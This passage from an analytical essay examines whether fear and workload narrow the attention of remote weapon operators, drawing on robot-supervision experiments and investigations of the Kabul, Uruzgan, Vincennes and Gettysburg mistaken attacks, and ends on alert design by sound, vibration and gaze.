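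Software could also display its uncertainty, for instance by showing "70% match" beside the box. This might help, since people in the 2000 experiment looked around more when cues were fallible. However, Yeh and Wickens changed how often the cues were right, and a percentage on a screen may have less effect than experience of actual mistakes. The percentage also describes only the marked vehicle, so a correct "99% match" doesn't tell an operator who is standing next to it, and could discourage them from checking.

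If the software can recognise people, it could mark them too, or sound an alert that redirects the operator's gaze. This would help the people it detects but could endanger anyone it misses. The operator might overlook an unmarked child beside three marked adults, much like the nuclear device beside the tank.

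## Operators who are not themselves in danger

Most participants in experiments on threat feared for their own safety because they expected an electric shock, thought they were deep under water, or faced a man with a gun. Many weapon operators face no such danger. Crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, can attack a vehicle in Syria from a cabin in Nevada or Lincolnshire. They may not experience the attentional narrowing that police officers report after a shooting.

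### Four things an operator can fear

Operators far from the fighting can still experience threat, because threat includes harm to people they must protect. Blair, a drone pilot who had flown gunships over Iraq, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, describe watching someone you care about go through something as entirely different from going through it yourself. If they are right, fear for a patrol differs in kind, not just in strength, from fear for oneself, and the two could affect attention differently.

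An operator can also fear killing the wrong person, or being judged for a mistake. Theories of attention suggest that these fears would draw attention to different cues. The predictions below are guesses based on those theories.

| What the operator fears | What probably gets more attention | What the operator may neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Being killed or injured | Whatever seems about to strike | Everything unrelated to survival |
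| The death of friendly troops | The people attacking them | Bystanders, and evidence about other tracks |
| Killing the wrong person | People near the target, and data that contradict its label | A second attacker elsewhere |
| Being judged | The operator's own worries, and whatever supervisors will check | Comparisons that require working memory |

Only the fear of wrongly killing someone gives the operator a reason to look for people at the edge of the frame. But an operator who is sure the road is empty won't feel that fear until after the attack, so it helps only if the operator already suspects that an innocent person might be there.

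These fears can also conflict. When a patrol is under fire, an operator may let soldiers die by waiting or kill a civilian by attacking. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, for example, American forces feared another bombing at the airport.

### What crews describe during a strike

Peter Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with members of Britain's Reaper drone community between 2016 and 2018. Almost all the crew members described surges of adrenaline and a racing heart before and during a strike, though for some these faded with experience. Lee once sat behind a sensor operator, who controls the drone's camera, as the operator guided a missile onto a man on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the missile's half-minute flight and then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest. For most crew members, starting the process of authorising a strike was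 enough to cause a surge, and a pilot might fire only once for every five or six times the process was started.

Lee attributes this arousal to the crews' knowledge that an imprecise shot could kill civilians or allied troops. They also know that people in the squadron's operations room, a headquarters in Qatar and various intelligence agencies may be watching live, and that colleagues may see the video at the next morning's briefing. Three of the four fears are therefore often present at once, and the interviews cannot separate their effects.

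One crew member told Lee that cancelled strikes were the ones that caused problems, because the crew left a threat in place and got no release from the tension. Noticing a civilian in time to cancel a strike can therefore be stressful too. Another very experienced crew member described being "absolutely cold" during a strike, with his heart rate "barely moving". Lee thought such reactions were rare.

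Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed people. They reported psychological responses most often when friendly troops had been in danger, or when an attack had caused or nearly caused unintended harm. The stakes for other people seem to have mattered more than high-definition video or long tracking, neither of which made an appreciable difference to crews' responses to killing. Blair and House, by contrast, argue that a crew's attachment to a target depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew watches.

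Distress over killing that begins after an attack is a separate subject from attention during it. The Intercept (2021) quotes a sensor operator whose worst day involved watching a son pick up the pieces of his father's body. That experience could contribute to later trauma, but it cannot explain a warning that the crew missed before firing. The article also describes bursts of adrenaline after successful shots in support of troops, which likewise came too late to affect the decision to fire.

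Direct reports of narrowing are harder to find. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Wayne Phelps's *On Killing Remotely* quotes an account of a remote killing in which the operator's reactions included tunnel vision and diminished sound. Phelps concludes that the mind does not distinguish an event on a screen from one nearby. This conclusion goes too far, because similar reactions can have different causes.

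Remote crews' attention probably narrows during a strike, even though they are not in danger themselves. Their arousal is high, they have one dominant task, and they believe other people will die if they get it wrong. Bahrick and colleagues found that extra pay alone shifted people's attention away from the edge of vision, so a crew probably scans the display differently during a strike than on a quiet night. But the interview studies of remote crews did not measure scanning, so they cannot show how large the change is or whether it makes crews miss civilians.

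### Stress measurements from a two-hour flight

In *Stress Profile in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers During 2 h Operating Mission*, Valenzano, Moscatelli and colleagues (2018) measured stress in six pilots and six sensor operators of the Italian Air Force during a daytime MQ-9 flight. They took saliva samples to measure amylase, an enzyme that tends to rise under stress, and recorded the skin's electrical response with an armband. The crew members filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after the flight.

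Average state anxiety rose from 27.3 to 31.7 (p < 0.01). The shark film in Stanković and colleagues' experiment raised students' anxiety by about 15 points, more than three times as much. Skin response was significantly above its starting level an hour into the flight and still significantly above it half an hour after the flight ended. Amylase fell below its starting level early in the flight and peaked 15 minutes after the flight ended.

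Valenzano and colleagues attribute the amylase pattern to the strain of take-off and landing. They mention no strike or weapon release, so their results cannot be taken as measurements of crews in an attack.

The evidence for stress is also weaker than it looks. When the researchers analysed pilots and sensor operators separately, skin response no longer changed significantly over time. They name pilots as the more stressed group in the abstract but sensor operators in the discussion. They also report a correlation of 0.21 between the rises in anxiety and skin response as statistically significant, but with 12 people a correlation normally has to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

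More important, the researchers did not test attention. An operator with a raised skin response might be checking every part of the display or staring at one vehicle. Stress markers can also rise without any danger. In *Effect of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mission Difficulty Level* (Wojciechowski, Wojtowicz and Błaszczyk, 2025), 14 drone pilots flew easy, medium and difficult routes in a racing simulator. Their average heart rate was 59.8 beats per minute on the easy route and 70.2 on the difficult one, although they risked only a bad score.

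### The robot that turned for home

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, measured where remote operators looked. Thirteen French defence staff in a closed room operated a real robot outdoors. They had to drive it close to a metal target and read the message on each side.

While participants were busy with the target, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began to return to base by itself. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission panel changed to "Back to base". Participants had practised this failure and knew to let the robot go.

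Nine of the 13 kept taking control with the joystick and driving the robot back towards the target. None of the nine looked at the battery icon in the 50 seconds they had to detect the problem, and all said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes. With only 13 people, the true rate of this behaviour could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) used the same mission in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* and randomly assigned people to two groups. Twelve received only the ordinary alerts. The other 11 also saw the video disappear for one second, an explanation of the robot's behaviour appear in its place for three seconds, and the video return with the explanation on top for three more.

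Eight of the 12 missed the ordinary alerts. All 11 people in the other group noticed the battery failure, and ten let the robot go. The last one knowingly carried on, believing there was enough power left, so a more noticeable alert would not have helped.

| After the battery failure | 2012: kept driving (9) | 2012: let the robot go (4) | 2011: ordinary alerts (12) | 2011: video interrupted (11) |
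|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above rest, beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Share of looking time on the video | 95.4% | 82.1% | 91.1% | 60.1% |
| Areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

In the 2012 paper, Dehais and colleagues suggest that stress from the conflict with the robot narrowed people's attention. They argue that the task at the centre of vision could not explain the change because it had not become more demanding. But nine participants were still driving and the other four had stopped, which could account for much of the difference in heart rate and gaze. The four had also scanned more of the screen since the start of the mission, so they may have had better scanning habits.

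The 2011 experiment is a better test of cause and effect. The two groups had similar heart rates until the battery failure. Afterwards, the average stayed near its resting level among people who had received the explanation. The other group's average was therefore higher at least partly because they didn't understand the robot or kept struggling with it. An investigator who found a racing heart and a missed warning in a drone crew could easily blame the miss on stress that it had actually caused.

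The two experiments may not be independent, because both recruited staff of similar age from the same institute. They are good evidence that remote operators can become so absorbed in a task that they miss an alert, which is a form of attentional tunneling. Because neither experiment varied danger, and nobody's life depended on the robot, they do not show how much fear would add to this effect. An operator who only supervises a weapon may be less absorbed than one who is driving a robot by hand.

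### Long watches and short strikes

Boredom, fatigue and workload could still explain most of the warnings that remote crews miss. Crews may watch one person for days or weeks before a strike. The partners of British crew members repeatedly told Lee that the crew members were always tired. *Wayne Phelps, On Killing Remotely*, the Modern War Institute's review of Phelps's book, describes units that move crews between day and night shifts every few weeks. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people who watched a pointer for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour.

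Quiet periods could account for most missed entries because they last much longer than strikes. Suppose an operator watches a house for six hours, the strike takes up the last ten minutes, and a civilian enters at a random moment. If the operator misses 10% of such entries during the quiet period and 40% during the strike, about 90% of the missed entries would occur in the quiet period.

In this invented example, about 97% of entries and 90% of misses would happen in the quiet period, even though the operator is four times as likely to miss any given entry during the strike. Fear could therefore have a strong effect on attention and still cause few of the misses.

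The calculation applies better to a strike on a house than to one on a vehicle on the road. A civilian who enters a house early in the watch may still be inside when the missile arrives, so failing to notice the entry can be fatal. A person who walks past a moving vehicle an hour before the attack is in no danger from it. On a road, the most important cues tend to appear in the last minute, when the operator's arousal is highest.

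A quiet watch can also turn into an emergency. An operator who has been half asleep may hear that a patrol is under attack and have to make a decision without having noticed what happened earlier. An investigator might then attribute a missed warning to fear, even though the warning may have appeared an hour before the operator became afraid.

Workload is a better-supported explanation than fear for alerts missed by remote crews, because people in the robot experiments missed alerts without being in physical danger. The evidence for fear comes from arousal during strikes and from results in other groups, so fear is a plausible additional cause, but this evidence is not enough to attribute a particular miss to it.

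### Operators within reach of attack

Some operators who watch the fighting on screens can be killed in it. The crew of a warship's combat information centre may have only seconds or minutes to decide whether a track is a missile heading for them. If they wrongly hold fire, they could die, whereas a Reaper crew that holds fire stays physically safe. Fear for their own lives should keep their attention on the display, but it could fix that attention on one track, making them miss data showing that the track is friendly. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American fighter in December 2024, was within reach of attack. Land-based air-defence crews are in a similar position when the missile is aimed at them, but they may instead be protecting a city many kilometres away.

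Front-line drone pilots in Ukraine face danger that may never appear on their displays. Artillery, glide bombs and other drones can reach their positions, and each army hunts the other's drone crews. Fear could draw a pilot's attention away from the video and towards the sound of an engine overhead. Many pilots wear goggles that block their view of their surroundings, so they may rely on teammates to watch for attacks. In the crews CSIS describes, someone else monitors the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, which may leave the pilot freer to concentrate on the target.

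Personal danger could fix a sailor's attention on the screen and pull a front-line drone pilot's attention away from it. Comparing the mistakes of sailors and front-line pilots with those of Reaper crews would not isolate the effect of danger, because other differences between the groups could also change what an operator misses. A front-line pilot may be cold and exhausted, and may have only minutes of battery left, while a ship's crew watches tracks rather than people.

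### An experiment that would separate the fears

A decisive experiment would keep the video, the radio calls and the task the same, and change only who suffers for which mistake. Volunteers could be divided among five conditions:

- The operator gets a mild electric shock for missing an attacker.
- A willing partner, who represents the patrol, gets the shock instead.
- The partner represents a civilian and gets a shock if the operator approves a wrongful attack.
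- Nobody gets a shock, but a senior officer judges the operator's performance.
- Mistakes have no consequences.

Half the operators in each condition would first spend two uneventful hours watching the display, so the researchers could compare the effect of a long watch with that of each fear. The video would include unexpected people beside the vehicle and at the edge of the frame. The researchers would record whether operators looked at these people and reported them before approving an attack. Afterwards, they would use a short questionnaire to check which fear each condition had produced.

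If fear for others narrows attention to the attackers, operators whose partner represents the patrol should miss more bystanders than operators whose mistakes have no consequences. If fear of a wrongful killing keeps attention on bystanders, operators whose partner represents a civilian should miss fewer than the no-consequence group.

If each volunteer saw only one unexpected person, the researchers would need about 160 people in each of the five conditions, or 800 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30% to 45%. Testing for an interaction with the long watch would require more. Campo had to draw on 13 squadrons for his 111 interviews, so a study of experienced crews would probably have to show each person several bystanders.

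No published experiment appears to have compared these four fears in weapon operators while measuring what they notice, though armed forces may have unreleased results. A cheaper first step would be to put eye trackers on crews during real missions and compare where they look when preparing strikes near friendly troops and when preparing strikes on isolated targets. Crews prepare many more strikes than they carry out, so the recordings would accumulate fairly quickly. However, the study could not separate the effect of fear for the troops from that of the extra radio traffic during a firefight.

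## Missed warnings in actual engagements

In four mistaken attacks by American forces, there were signs that the target was not what the attackers believed. In Kabul and in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, they attacked people they had followed on drone video. In the other two cases, the crews of the cruisers USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg fired at aircraft they had misidentified. Investigators had video, system recordings and testimony, but apparently no eye-tracking data. They could often establish whether a console had displayed a warning and whether anyone had mentioned it, but it was much harder to tell why an operator had failed to notice or use it.

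### A child in a Kabul courtyard

On 29 August 2021, an American MQ-9 Reaper fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a walled courtyard near Kabul airport, killing three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Khan (2023) reports in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* that intelligence on the day of the strike warned of another attack involving a white Corolla.

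Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to his office's fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). His full report is classified, but he described it to journalists. Stars and Stripes reports that his team could see a child in the video of the compound two minutes before the launch. Said called the child "100% not obvious" and said that a viewer would have to be looking for it. He said of the operators, "They 100% did not pick up on the child," according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

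If Said is right, the display showed the warning and nobody noticed it, a failure that attentional narrowing could explain. But accounts differ on what the strike team could see. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes a sworn statement from someone who learned, about 25 minutes after the strike, that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard", which suggests something hid them from view. The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* describes the released footage as hard to make out at times. These accounts are compatible if one child was briefly visible and the others were not.

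A CIA drone was also following the car. Khan reports that its camera showed children, possibly inside the car, moments before impact. If someone watching the feed recognised them, any warning either did not reach the strike team or came too late, as the Reaper may already have fired its missile. The pages of the military investigation that Khan obtained mention a drone outside military control, but not what its camera showed.

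Members of the strike team did notice people in the courtyard. One official told investigators that he or she took them for part of the plot, partly because someone shut the gate right behind the car and someone was running. Khan does not identify the runner. If it was a child, the team noticed the child but mistook them for an accomplice, which is a different failure from not noticing anyone.

The best-documented rival explanation is expectation, which Said called confirmation bias. Over eight hours, analysts interpreted the careful loading of a package and an "erratic route" as signs of a bomb plot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they also saw Ahmadi's car at a handover of a computer bag, the type of bag the airport bomber had used. Ahmadi was picking up his employer's laptop. These mistakes built up over hours, so they are closer to tunneling on a hypothesis and cannot be explained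 by a burst of fear just before launch.

The expectation of an attack had some basis. The next day, someone fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the building where the tracking had begun.

Workload and communication are also plausible causes. The strike cell in Qatar was following several vehicles and possible threats at once, and its support teams could add context only through a secure chat. An operator who looks away from the video to read a message may miss a child who is visible for only a few seconds. Said recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, wider sharing of information, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians.

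The operators believed they were protecting troops at the airport, so the threat was real to them, which is what matters for attentional narrowing. It is less clear how much time pressure they were under. New intelligence indicated that the attack would not come until the following day, but they worried about losing track of the car.

Attentional narrowing remains a plausible explanation, because a child was a low-priority cue for people looking for a bomber. But a calm crew might also have missed such a faint figure. The published descriptions omit the child's position in the frame, so the case provides no evidence on whether narrowing depends on a cue's position or its importance.

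### What the ground commander heard in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on a convoy in Uruzgan, killing up to 23 Afghans and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A Predator crew based in the United States had been watching the vehicles for a Special Forces commander on the ground.

*U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) describes the findings of Army Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack for the commander of US forces in Afghanistan. Somebody spotted two children near the vehicles before the attack, but the drone crew's reports left the ground commander thinking that everyone in the convoy was an armed fighter. The children were therefore on the display, but the warning did not reach the ground commander in a form that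 could have stopped the attack.

Narrowing of vision cannot explain why a warning was lost after somebody had noticed it, but it might explain part of what happened next. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* quotes McHale as writing that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. A crew member absorbed in looking for rifles may ignore a message about children because they never properly take it in, but they would have to understand the message before they could downplay it.

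The crew had strong reasons to expect fighters, because intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack the ground force. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on McHale's files, adds that the controller who directed aircraft for the ground force stressed the need for positive identification before any attack. This requirement gave everyone a reason to look for weapons in particular.

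The crew may also have feared for the troops. An AC-130 gunship had covered them until 05:34, and its commander later told McHale he knew the troops would be in greater danger once it left. The Predator pilot told his crew, "So it's us." Fear could have drawn the crew's attention away from bystanders, but a wish to help the troops could also have biased their reports without affecting what they saw.

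Severe time pressure is a weak explanation for this stage of the mission, because the ground commander thought the vehicles were still too far away and chose to wait. Someone could have used the delay to settle the question about the children.

The helicopter crews stopped after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present. They noticed this cue in the middle of an attack, even though it contradicted what they had been told. Their reaction is evidence that arousal does not always stop people from using an unexpected cue, at least when the cue is as conspicuous as the clothing was. The crews may also have had a better view than the drone gave.

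Investigators put much of the blame on poor communication and inexperience. McHale found that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. The US Air Force (2010) listed discrepancies in communication, information exchange, experience levels and decision-making.

After the attack, commanders waited nearly 12 hours to report "ample evidence" of civilian casualties while they sought confirmation. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* notes that the special operations headquarters initially refused to report the likely deaths, although the drone video showed women and children. Nobody needed to make a split-second decision by then, so an organisation can evidently withhold an unwelcome report even when attentional narrowing is not a factor.

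### The altitude recorded on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which stored the aircraft's position second by second.

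| Distance from the ship, nautical miles | Recorded altitude, feet | Altitude that crew members later recalled, feet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | About 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800; 7,000–8,000; 6,000–7,000 |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000, from two people who placed it 6 miles away |

The aircraft climbed continuously until the first missile hit it, but several people remembered it descending, which would have made an attack seem more likely.

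Any operator who had selected the aircraft's track could see its correct altitude on a small readout at their own console, but the large screens that the captain and his main advisers used could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider this design.

Some of the crew read the altitude correctly. In successive radio warnings to the aircraft, they gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, which matched the recordings. The false reports began shortly afterwards, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the ship's leaders, announced over an internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds later, the captain decided to fire.

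Navy medical officers suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation" and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". But if the coordinator read a rising number as a falling one, he noticed the cue and misread it. Attentional narrowing could still have contributed if he was looking only at the range and the identity.

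Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or reported only the range while listeners took it for altitude. As the aircraft approached, its range fell while its altitude rose. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have thought the aircraft was descending through 12,000, 11,000 and 10,000 feet. The coordinator later recalled that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and 10 miles away when the missiles launched, which fits a mix-up between the two numbers but does not prove one.

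The figure of 7,800 feet was the aircraft's recorded altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreckage fell. One operator remembered it as the altitude just before launch and testified that he had not been able to get it out of his mind. Without the recordings, investigators might have taken this vivid memory as good evidence of what the console had displayed before the attack.

The case for attentional narrowing is stronger for the senior anti-air warfare officer, who sat beside the captain. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that a quick look at the console directly in front of this officer would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer passed on the false report that it was descending. He explained that he had reacted to people he considered reliable rather than to the data, so trust in colleagues may be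 enough to explain why he did not check. He was also busy relaying radio reports about the air and surface battles, which Fogarty thought made it harder for him to assess the track himself.

Captain Will Rogers had his display centred on the gunboats, which he considered the most immediate danger. He made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the aircraft as a possible threat. In that time, an officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but this does not establish that he considered the warning properly.

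The coordinator testified that he repeated his reports at every opportunity because he feared that the ship's leaders, who were concentrating on the boats, were forgetting about the aircraft. If he misread the altitude, repeating his reports made the error more harmful.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, offers a rough comparison. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing them. The frigate's captain did not consider the aircraft a threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the frigate's specialists recognised the civilian transponder code at almost the same moment as the Vincennes fired. The less threatened crew interpreted the track better but did not get a warning through in time. The frigate was not fighting the gunboats, and the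 aircraft was not heading straight for it, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of fear from those of workload or the ships' different views of the flight.

Expectation and procedure also contributed. Commanders had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport the airliner took off from. The Vincennes's identification supervisor had left his equipment set to receive signals from the area around that airport for almost 90 seconds, so the signal he attributed to the airliner may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. An inexperienced officer was coordinating the ship's air defence. The captain of the Sides thought Rogers was too aggressive. If he was right, that would explain the decision to fire without any failure of attention.

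Knowing the correct altitude might not have prevented the attack. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered the warnings.

### Faulty identification and cease-fire calls on USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the destroyed jet for one of the anti-ship missiles that Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at American ships. They also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the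 Navy's investigation report, released in December 2025 with many conclusions redacted.

Much of the failure happened before anyone could have noticed a warning on a display. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) queries an aircraft's transponder to tell friendly aircraft from others. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing intermittent IFF faults, including outdated information and a failure to match signals to tracks. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

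The Washington Times (2025) reported that the shift changed while the jets were returning to their carrier, and that the new operators did not know the IFF system was not working. This is the clearest of the four cases in which operators lacked a warning about system status. If the console did not show the fault and nobody mentioned it at the handover, even a calm operator would have trusted the absence of a friendly signal.

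The crew also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators blamed distractions on watch and the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Some of the distraction could have been attentional narrowing, but the false belief is enough to explain why the crew did not question the identification.

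At 23:25 GMT, the carrier strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which indicated friendly aircraft, where the system had previously identified a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Inattentional deafness could have kept them from hearing the calls, but so could noise or a busy channel. They may instead have heard the calls but doubted the caller or not understood which engagement the caller meant.

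The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report, but the Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch and would have made the third jet safer, but it could not have recalled the first missile.

Investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. This does not explain how he lost it, since faulty data, divided attention or fear could have been the cause. The investigators also judged that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, so faulty equipment did not fully excuse it.

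U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means crew members challenge a decision they think is wrong. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, so a different crew could have faced the same misleading display.

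The ship was certainly under threat, because it was within reach of Houthi missiles. Fatigue is also plausible at that hour, although the Navy's summary does not list it as a cause. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered the incident preventable despite the operational pressure. Equipment faults and the poor handover explain so much of the error that there is little need to assume strong attentional narrowing as well.

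The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may eventually provide another case. No published findings appear to establish what the displays showed or what the operators noticed, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against narrowing.

### Why hindsight rarely proves an attentional cause

Investigators already know what warning to look for. Said's team knew that children had died in the Kabul strike and could replay the video as often as they liked. The strike cell was watching a suspected bomber in real time, and may have found it almost impossible to notice a child who is easy to find after repeated viewings.

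Investigators also study disasters far more often than attacks in which the crew noticed the warning. A dozen cases of frightened crews missing a civilian would be weak evidence that fear contributed, unless one also knew how often frightened crews notice civilians and how often calm crews miss them.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the calm crews matter. Let *q*₀ be the probability that a calm crew misses a particular warning, and *q*₁ the probability that a threatened crew misses it. If threat never helps a crew notice the warning, the share of the threatened crews' misses that threat caused is

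(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁.

Suppose calm crews miss a barely visible child 80% of the time and threatened crews 90%. Threat then causes only about 11% of the threatened crews' misses. If the child is easy to see and the rates are 10% and 40%, threat causes 75% of their misses. An investigator cannot tell from a single miss by a frightened crew which case applies.

The share of misses caused by threat cannot exceed 1 − *q*₀, so testing calm people is enough to set an upper limit. For example, the Air Force could show the Kabul footage at normal speed to 40 analysts who did not recognise the case, giving them the same intelligence and task as the strike cell. If 36 of them missed the child, threat could account for at most about 10% of such misses, or 23% after allowing for sampling error. If only four missed the child, the limit would rise to about 90%, but eight hours of growing suspicion could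 still explain the strike cell's failure. Analysts who have never heard of the strike may also be hard to find.

The Vincennes's tapes show which track each operator had selected, so investigators could tell who had the correct altitude on a console, but not who looked at it. Testimony cannot reliably establish this, as the false memory of 7,800 feet shows. Witnesses may also face punishment, which gives them a reason to emphasise stress or bad equipment.

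The four cases therefore support narrowing to different degrees, depending on the type of warning.

| Warning type | Case | What happened | Strength of the case for narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the frame edge | Kabul: a child visible about two minutes before launch, at an unpublished position in the frame | The operators did not notice the child, or did not recognise the person they saw as a child | Moderate: the operators feared an attack and had little reason to look for children, but a calm crew might also have missed so faint a figure |
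| Contradictory track values | Vincennes: a recorded climb and a reported descent | One crew member misread or misreported the altitude, and a senior officer did not check it | Moderate for the officer who did not check, but trust and workload also explain it; weak for the false report |
| Changes in system status | Gettysburg: an IFF fault | The new watch did not know about the fault | Very weak: the equipment and the handover explain the failure |
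| Spoken objections | Vincennes: "possible COMAIR" | The captain acknowledged the call but still fired | Weak: he heard the objection, though he may not have considered it fully |
| Spoken objections | Gettysburg: "Stop shooting at us" and cease-fire calls | People ignored the calls or did not hear them | Weak to moderate for unheard calls; weak for ignored ones |
| Spoken objections | Uruzgan: a report of two children | The crew told the ground commander that the vehicles held only armed insurgents | Weak: somebody had noticed the children, and expectation and poor communication explain the rest |

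## Tactile, auditory and gaze-based alerts

An operator studying the vehicle has to look away to read a message elsewhere on the console, but can hear a tone or feel a vibration without moving their eyes. Some designers therefore use sound or vibration for alerts. Others track the operator's gaze and mark whatever the operator has neglected, or briefly remove the picture that holds their attention.

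### Multiple resource theory

Kahneman thought that all tasks draw on one limited supply of effort. This does not fully explain why some pairs of tasks interfere with each other more than other pairs that are just as hard. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), argues that people have several partly separate supplies, and that two tasks interfere more when they need the same ones. He distinguishes the supplies in four ways:

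- Stage: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Code: spatial tasks use different resources from verbal ones.
- Sense: hearing uses different resources from sight.
- Visual channel: focal vision reads text and recognises objects, while ambient vision covers the whole visual field and picks up movement and orientation.

A simple version of the theory rates each task's difficulty from 0 to 2, adds the two ratings, and then adds a point for each of four ways the tasks can overlap, giving a total from 0 to 8. In the example below, searching the drone video is difficult (2), while listening to the radio and taking in an alert are both easy (1 each). Wickens had not yet added touch to his model, so the last row assumes that touch counts as a separate sense.

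| Alert | Interference with searching the video | Interference with listening to the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol on the map | 7 | 3 |
| Written message | 6 | 4 |
| Spoken message | 4 | 5 |
| Vibration that indicates a direction | 5 | 3 |

The spoken message interferes least with the search but most with the radio. An operator whose patrol is under attack may be searching and using the radio at once, and the vibration has the lowest interference score for the two tasks combined.

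In a driving simulator, a similar formula accounted for 98% of the variation in drivers' responses to hazards across nine conditions. The formula predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. *Compensatory strategies for managing the workload demands of a multimodal reserve capacity* (2009) also reports that people were worse at monitoring a display when their second task was visual too.

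The theory predicts how much two tasks will interfere, but not which one a person will neglect. Wickens lists attentional tunneling as one of the problems the theory leaves open. Another is auditory preemption, in which a sound draws people away from something more important. An operator may therefore have plenty of auditory capacity left and still not attend to an alarm.

### From noticing an alert to acting on it

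For an alert to work, the operator must detect it, interpret it, look at the right place, and act. A vibration can help with detection without helping with the other three steps.

For the second step, Sarter says in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that people should be able to notice an alert while continuing their task and judge its importance without turning to examine it. A plain buzz meets only the first requirement, because the operator has to stop and find out what it means.

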